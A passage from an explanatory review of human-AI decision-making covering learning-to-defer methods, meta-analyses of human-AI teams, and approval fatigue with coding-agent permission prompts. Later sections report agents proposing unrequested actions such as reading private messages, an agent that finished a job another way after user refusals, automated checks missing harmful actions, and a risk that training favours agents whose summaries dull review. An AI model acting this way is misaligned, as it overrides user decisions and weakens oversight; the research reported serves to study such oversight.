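A system can also reduce total errors while concentrating them on one group of people. Mozannar and Sontag tested this on tweets by comparing how often harmless ones were wrongly flagged in African-American English and in other English. The gap was about 23 percentage points for a classifier and 3 for a simulated moderator. When a program sent each tweet to whichever of the two was predicted to be more reliable, the gap grew to 45 points. A platform therefore has to measure the gap for the combined system, since it can't work it out from the gaps for the classifier and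 the moderator alone.

### FALCON and the tired expert

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which specificity was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Most deferral methods nevertheless assume that the expert is equally reliable all day. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), for instance, lists changes in experts' behaviour as outside its theory.

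FALCON, which Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) present in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, takes account of how many cases a person has already handled. It uses a curve that first rises, as the person warms up, and then falls:

up to the peak (n ≤ p): accuracy = start + (peak − start) × (n / p)²

after the peak (n > p): accuracy = base + (peak − base) / (1 + exp(s × (n − q)))

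Here n is the number of cases the person has handled in the session, p is the number at which accuracy peaks, q is the midpoint of the decline and s is its steepness. "Start", "peak" and "base" are levels of accuracy. One example curve starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. In a session of 200 cases, the peak comes after 10 cases and the midpoint after 75. Accuracy is 98% after 50 cases, 85% after 75 and 72% after 100.

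FALCON bases each deferral decision on a state made up of the current case and the person's workload so far. The workload rises by one only when a case goes to the person, and each deferral can make the person less accurate on later cases. It may therefore be better for the model to decide a moderately hard case now, even if the person would do slightly better on it, so that the person is fresher for a very hard one.

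The deferral rule learns through reinforcement learning over many simulated sessions, with a reward for each correct final decision. The developer sets a lower and an upper bound on the share of cases that go to the person. When the share is outside these bounds, a penalty grows until the share is back within them. Bounds of 55% and 65%, for example, give a coverage of about 40%, meaning that the model decides about 40% of the cases without the person.

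Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four other deferral methods on four image datasets. The scores below summarise accuracy across all coverage levels, from 0% to 100%.

| Collection | Task | FALCON | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cifar100 | Sort everyday images into 100 classes | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Chaoyang | Sort colon tissue into four classes | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Flickr10K | Label photographs with one of eight emotions | 64.4 | 63.3 |
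| MiceBone | Sort microscope images of collagen into three classes | 86.1 | 84.6 |

FALCON's advantage was larger when the simulated person tired faster. On Cifar100, when the methods had trained on the same pattern of fatigue, FALCON beat the best alternative by 0.8 points if the person stayed accurate throughout, 3.8 with normal fatigue and 5.0 with rapid fatigue. If the person hardly tired, dividing the cases brought no improvement with any method.

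These experiments replace the person with a formula that gives the right answer with the probability on the curve and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random. The difficulty of an image affects neither the formula's chance of error nor its simulated fatigue. Zhang and colleagues report that FALCON generalises to unseen experts, but those experts are the same formula with different settings. For what they describe as a real-world human study, they applied a curve published in 1997 to the colon images. That curve shows radiologists' recall on mammograms falling from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, but none of those radiologists used FALCON. The researchers acknowledge in their conclusion that the evaluation relies on simulated human performance.

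The results show that a deferral rule can make good use of a roughly accurate fatigue curve. They can't establish whether a particular doctor follows such a curve, or whether people's fatigue, including the habit of approving prompts without reading them, depends mainly on how many cases they handle.

Mou and colleagues' program learns from an expert's record how accuracy changes over a session, instead of relying on a chosen formula for fatigue. It also uses the expert's latest known result. In one test, they replayed 200 real answers from each of three people who had labelled everyday images. Accuracy was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with ordinary deferral, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. This is closer to real behaviour than FALCON's formula, but they had trained the program on accuracy curves built from those same answers. Predicting the same person's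 work on another day would be harder.

Most of the gain came from learning how the expert's performance usually changes over time. In simulations, the program kept nearly all of its advantage without any feedback on the expert's results. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but the program receives it only for cases it has deferred and someone has later checked. If the program classifies a doctor as tired and stops sending cases, it gets no feedback to show when the doctor has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to find out. They also warn that employers could use the records to monitor individual workers.

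### Tests with real people

Simple triage is already used in Scotland's eye screening and, according to Mozannar and Sontag, on online platforms that filter obvious violations automatically and leave the rest to moderators. The learned methods have much less practical evidence supporting them. The experiments with DeCCaF, FALCON and Mou and colleagues' program all used stored or simulated human decisions, and Mou and colleagues say theirs needs validation with real clinicians or moderators before any high-stakes use.

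Replaying old decisions assumes that people would have given the same answers if they had seen a different selection of cases. A trial in *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on this assumption. The researchers first found that deferral rules tend to hand over disproportionately many cases from classes that were rare in training. When they made one type of galaxy scarce in a training set, that type accounted for about 90% of the deferred images under two rules and 67% under a third.

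They then asked 226 people recruited online to classify 150 deferred images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Some participants saw equal numbers of each, some saw 90% smooth galaxies and others saw 10%. Participants with the even mix were right 75% of the time, compared with about 65% for those with either uneven mix. They did worse on whichever type was more common. Accuracy on smooth galaxies was 79% when these were rare, 72% when the mix was even and 62% when they made up most of the set.

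This is the opposite of airport screening, where people tend to miss rare dangerous objects. Pesenti and colleagues think the participants expected a more even mix and became suspicious after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the uneven sets, participants who switched answers after a long run were more likely to be wrong. The averages fit this explanation. With 90% smooth galaxies, participants were right about 62% of the smooth ones and 86% of the others. The average of the two, 74%, is almost the same as with the even mix, so participants seem to have been just as good at telling galaxies apart but too ready to choose the rarer type.

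The participants weren't experts, received no feedback and had only a few practice images, so doctors who know how common a disease is may behave differently. The researchers also set the proportions themselves and didn't measure the combined accuracy of people and model. Still, the trial shows that a deferral rule can change the human error rate it is meant to predict. In Raghu and colleagues' notation, f depends on x, k and the other cases the person receives.

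Pesenti and colleagues review earlier trials with mixed results. Hemmer and colleagues (2023) found that people felt more capable and more satisfied working on cases a model had deferred than on random ones. Bondi and colleagues (2022) found that showing people the model's prediction for a deferred case shifted their answers towards it.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that deferred cases may not be a balanced mix. The eye clinic could also add some photographs that the algorithm has already cleared, without marking them. This would make the mix less predictable. Like England's rechecks of normal results, it would use up readings but catch some missed patients.

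## When does human review improve the result?

Designers who send a decision to a person assume that the person will improve it. Researchers test this by comparing people working with AI against people alone and against the AI alone. The combination often does better than one but worse than the other.

### Better than people, worse than the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that had measured people, AI and the combination. The experiments scored performance in different ways, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g, which is roughly:

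g = (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation of the scores

People working with AI did better on average than people alone, with an effect size of +0.64 over 370 comparisons. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI help did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combination did worse on average than the better of the people or the AI alone in the same experiment, with an effect size of −0.23 (95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the measures studied, using only the stronger of the two would usually have been better.

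Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments in which Cabrera and colleagues gave people the same kind of advice, from equally accurate AI systems, on different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people who made the final decision with the AI's advice were 14 percentage points more accurate than people without it, but four points less accurate than the AI alone. With the birds, people and the AI together did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the advice. The pooled results fit this idea. Compared with the better of the two alone, the combination's performance was 0.46 higher where people were stronger and 0.54 lower where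 the AI was stronger.

Results also differed by type of task. A person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing from a fixed set of options (−0.27), but better when creating something, such as a text or an image (+0.19). That gain comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work gives each side more opportunity to do what it does best, since even an original text has routine parts that AI can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then chose the final answer. Only three experiments assigned them separate subtasks in advance, too few to show whether this helps.

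The losses in these results are relative to the AI alone, so they don't support Wilson and colleagues' inference that better models may lead to poorer outcomes. Compared with people alone, the combination gained more when the AI was stronger (+0.74). A better model can therefore improve a clinic's final decisions while increasing the loss from letting a doctor overrule it.

The comparison with the better of people or AI alone is also demanding, because the researchers had both sets of scores and knew which was better. A clinic that has never tested its doctors and its model on the same patients would have to guess. The analysis also leaves out tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone.

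### Newer studies and the role of feedback

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the numbers, collecting 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers by 26 October 2026. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.35), although only 171 comparisons included a test of the AI alone. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have made errors that nobody has found.

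In the newer studies, combinations of people and AI did better on both comparisons when each handled different parts of the work. This is only a correlation, and tasks that are easy to divide may differ in other ways. One encouraging result from 2024 did not clearly recur. The combination beat people alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where people were stronger.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a different explanation for the losses. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical participant had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice, and never learned which answers were right. Such a participant has little chance of finding out when the AI is reliable.

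Only ten of the papers included conditions where participants received the correct answers as feedback. In those conditions, the average effect relative to the better of the human or the AI alone was +0.12, compared with −0.17 in the others, but both figures are uncertain. When the AI also explained its advice, the average was +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it, and only the negative figure was clearly different from zero. No experiment varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern.

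If feedback does help, many real reviewers are at a disadvantage because they get little of it. A doctor who overrules the eye clinic's model may never learn whether the patient had the disease. The clinic could have a retinal specialist grade a sample of these disagreements and send the results to the doctors, though this would require extra readings.

### Three ways review goes wrong

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept advice that is plainly wrong. Anthropic reports an experiment in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.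 Unlike FALCON's simulated fatigue, this decline comes from real people, though habit may explain it as well as tiredness.

Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped six that it had missed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so human review would have added about half a percentage point. Anthropic used the study to support making the automated check its default. The testers also weren't risking their own files, and developers working on their own projects might be more careful.

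An algorithm's advice can also change people's decisions differently for different groups. In an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), people recruited online estimated the risk of releasing criminal defendants before trial, some with the help of an algorithm's risk score. Even those who saw the score predicted less accurately than the algorithm. Using the scores also led participants to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. A court that checked only the algorithm for bias would miss this effect, because it arose from how people used the scores.

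The third problem, which takes longer to appear, is what Bainbridge (1983) called an irony of automation. Machines take over the routine work that kept people skilled and aware of what was happening, and leave them the parts that nobody could automate. People then have to step in at the hardest moments with the least practice. Triage does this by design, since it gives the software the easy photographs and the doctors the difficult ones, and after some years the clinic may have doctors who rarely see a normal retina.

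*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Some early evidence for the argument comes from programming. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Balepur and colleagues in which students using coding agents were better at completing tasks at first but understood the code less well. Students who don't understand the code are poorly placed to review the agent's later work. Because the study covers learners, it can't show whether experienced programmers lose skills they already have.

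### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Anthropic attributes the high rate largely to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The approval rate alone can't establish whether users review requests carefully. Suppose an agent asks for permission 1,000 times, and 20 of the requests are harmful. A careful user refuses all 20 harmful requests and ten harmless ones. A careless user refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97% of the requests, but the careless user stops fewer than one harmful action on average. To tell the two users apart, someone has to know which requests were harmful, as in the experiment with the planted commands.

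People can approve most requests and still be selective. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 94.1% of the necessary ones and blocked 59.6% of the others.

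Even the 59.6% partly depends on what counts as going too far. Most participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many users might welcome. Excluding that action, the share blocked rises to about 68%. These participants did much better than the professional testers, but they faced only 18 prompts, and more than a third deserved a refusal. In ordinary use, harmful requests are probably much rarer, and people have far more time to form a habit of approving.

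### How programmers decide what to allow

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Some people chose more than one answer, since the same person may read one request closely and approve the next by default.

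Respondents said they review requests more closely when more could go wrong. Of them, 76.6% look harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain wider privileges, and 63.6% look harder at unexpected requests. Nearly everyone was more comfortable with an agent that only reads. A majority said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

A third admitted becoming less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after repeatedly seeing similar requests. Another described reading nothing when a deadline was three hours away. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals. An approval may mean that the user wants the agent to do the same again, or only that the user was in a hurry.

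A refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee rejected several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and finished the job another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent had respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between forbidding one action and forbidding the whole approach. For example, a user could forbid an agent from opening a password file, or from doing anything that requires the password.

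These answers are self-reported, and the planted commands suggest that people may describe their own behaviour too favourably. The volunteers may also have had unusually strong views about permissions. Still, the answers describe how people decide where to focus their attention, which an approval rate does not measure.

### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell and colleagues mostly blame the way companies design agents. Users have to supervise an agent while pursuing their own goal. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and presents them in whatever form suits its own processing. Long stretches without problems also give users little reason to stay alert.

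Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that could make this worse. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an agent. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training could favour agents that write them, which would make careful review even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and don't claim to have observed the full loop.

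Their remedies include regular breaks, moving people between tasks, and practice without AI. Reviewers could also write down their own judgement before they see the agent's, so that its answer doesn't become their starting point. To measure attention, an employer could plant known errors in the agent's work and give reviewers who miss them a rest or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge performance.

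The paper bases its argument on other people's research and doesn't test its remedies on agents. Some of the remedies also use up the time that an agent is supposed to save. But the paper is right that telling users to double-check everything, without making the checks feasible, is unlikely to work.

### Narrowing the choice

Another approach changes what the reviewer has to decide. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), an AI system removes the worst options and leaves the final choice to a person. This resembles level 3 of the ten-level automation scale, except that the person can't go back to the full list.

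They tested it with a game in which players fight a forest fire on a grid of 100 tiles. At each step the player picks one burning tile to put out, while the others may spread the fire to their neighbours. An AI system scores every burning tile, and the program rescales the scores so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A tile remains available if:

score + small random boost ≥ 1 − ε

Suppose four tiles score 1, 0.94, 0.80 and 0, and ignore the random boost. With ε at 0.1, the player can choose between the first two tiles. With ε at 0.25, the player can choose among the first three, and with ε at 1, any of the four. With ε at 0, only the first tile is available, so the AI has in effect made the decision.

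The researchers recruited 1,600 people, who each played ten games with different values of ε. At the best value, around 0.1, players scored 29.65% better than people with a free choice and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. The combination therefore did better than either alone, even though the AI was much stronger than the unaided players. This is probably because players no longer had to judge when to trust the AI. The program prevented their worst mistakes, and they could still improve on the AI's ranking when several tiles scored almost the same.

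The margin over the AI is small, and the researchers tested only one toy game and found the best setting by trying many on the same group of players. In a real emergency, the best option might be one the AI has wrongly scored as terrible, and this design would hide it. The person is necessary but has less control than someone who can overrule the AI. The design therefore suits tasks where the AI's low scores are reliable but its highest few are not.

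Combining human and AI judgements can also improve results without showing people the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements is well known to outperform either alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses for more than 2,100 written cases. Groups combining people and AI models were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone, because people and AI made different mistakes. But professionals still have to read and diagnose the cases, so this approach improves accuracy without reducing their work.

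### Fewer and larger approvals

People could review plans or batches of finished work instead of single steps. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent could complete a logical unit of work and present all the changes together. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 people preferred to confirm some intermediate steps instead of only the final result, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

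Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Mitchell and colleagues point to research on experienced developers who treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. Someone still has to compare the finished work with the plan.

Another option is to ask people only about actions with serious consequences. In Claude Code's auto mode, reading files and editing them within the project skip the automated check, partly because developers can undo such edits. Commands, web access and changes outside the project go through the check. Human review resumes if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Salerno and colleagues also suggest that the prompt show whether an action is reversible, which would help people focus on irreversible ones.

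Yan's experiment tested two ways of asking the user less often. In one, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the user. In the other, participants set standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. For each kind, they could tell the agent to go ahead, ask, or never do it.

| | Person decides on every action | Model passes some, person decides on the rest | Person sets standing rules |
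|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

With the model, each person saw eight fewer prompts, but the share of unrequested actions blocked fell by about six points. The model had passed all seven unrequested actions to the participants, so the participants, not the model, allowed the ones that went ahead. A model that wrongly allowed some of them without asking would do worse.

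The standing rules gave the weakest protection. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When the prompts came, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among people who decided on everything, so fewer prompts did not make people more careful. Yan can't say exactly why, because the designs differed in several ways and some participants with standing rules joined after random assignment had ended.

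An automated filter also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what its employees wanted, an early version of its check missed 17%. Often the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic concedes that switching to the check could be a step backwards for someone who already reads every request carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

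### Keeping a person for other reasons

Human review can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) accept that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation. In those cases, the useful question is whether AI helps the person, which can be tested by comparing people using AI with people working alone.

One reason for human review is accountability, meaning that somebody has to explain a decision and answer for it. Another is contestability, meaning that the person affected can challenge the decision and have it changed. Suppose a lender's model refuses a loan because of a missed payment, but the applicant has a letter from the bank admitting it lost the money. The model has no way to take in the letter, but an employee with the authority to reverse the refusal can read it and do so. This matters a great deal to the applicant,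 even though it may barely change the lender's accuracy across thousands of applications.

The lender can make its decisions contestable without having a person approve each one, as long as someone is available when an applicant objects. European data law provides for this kind of human intervention in some cases. Accountability may not require a person to approve every decision either, if a named manager is responsible for the system and can change it.

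There is little evidence on how well human review delivers these benefits. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most of them reported benefits from combining people and AI, but usually measured these over a short period and on a single task. The studies often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested them.

A nominal reviewer can even weaken accountability. Wilson and colleagues quote Green (2022), who argues that policies requiring human oversight let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". The agency can blame the reviewer, who may have lacked the time or information to find the fault. Wilson and colleagues see a similar incentive in a proposed EU liability law, since withdrawn, that excluded systems in which a human played a role. A company could have benefited by describing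 its product as one of these systems.

To test for what they call humanwashing, they tell readers to ask what effect the human reviewer has on decisions and whether anyone has measured it. The charge is fair when a company advertises human review and can't answer those questions, but it would be unfair to a lender whose staff regularly reverse refusals after hearing from applicants, even if overall accuracy stayed the same.

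A lender could support its claim by publishing how many decisions its reviewers see, how long they spend on each, how many they reverse and how many planted errors they catch. The time per decision would be especially useful, because even a clerk with full authority to reverse the refusal can't read the bank's letter in seven seconds.
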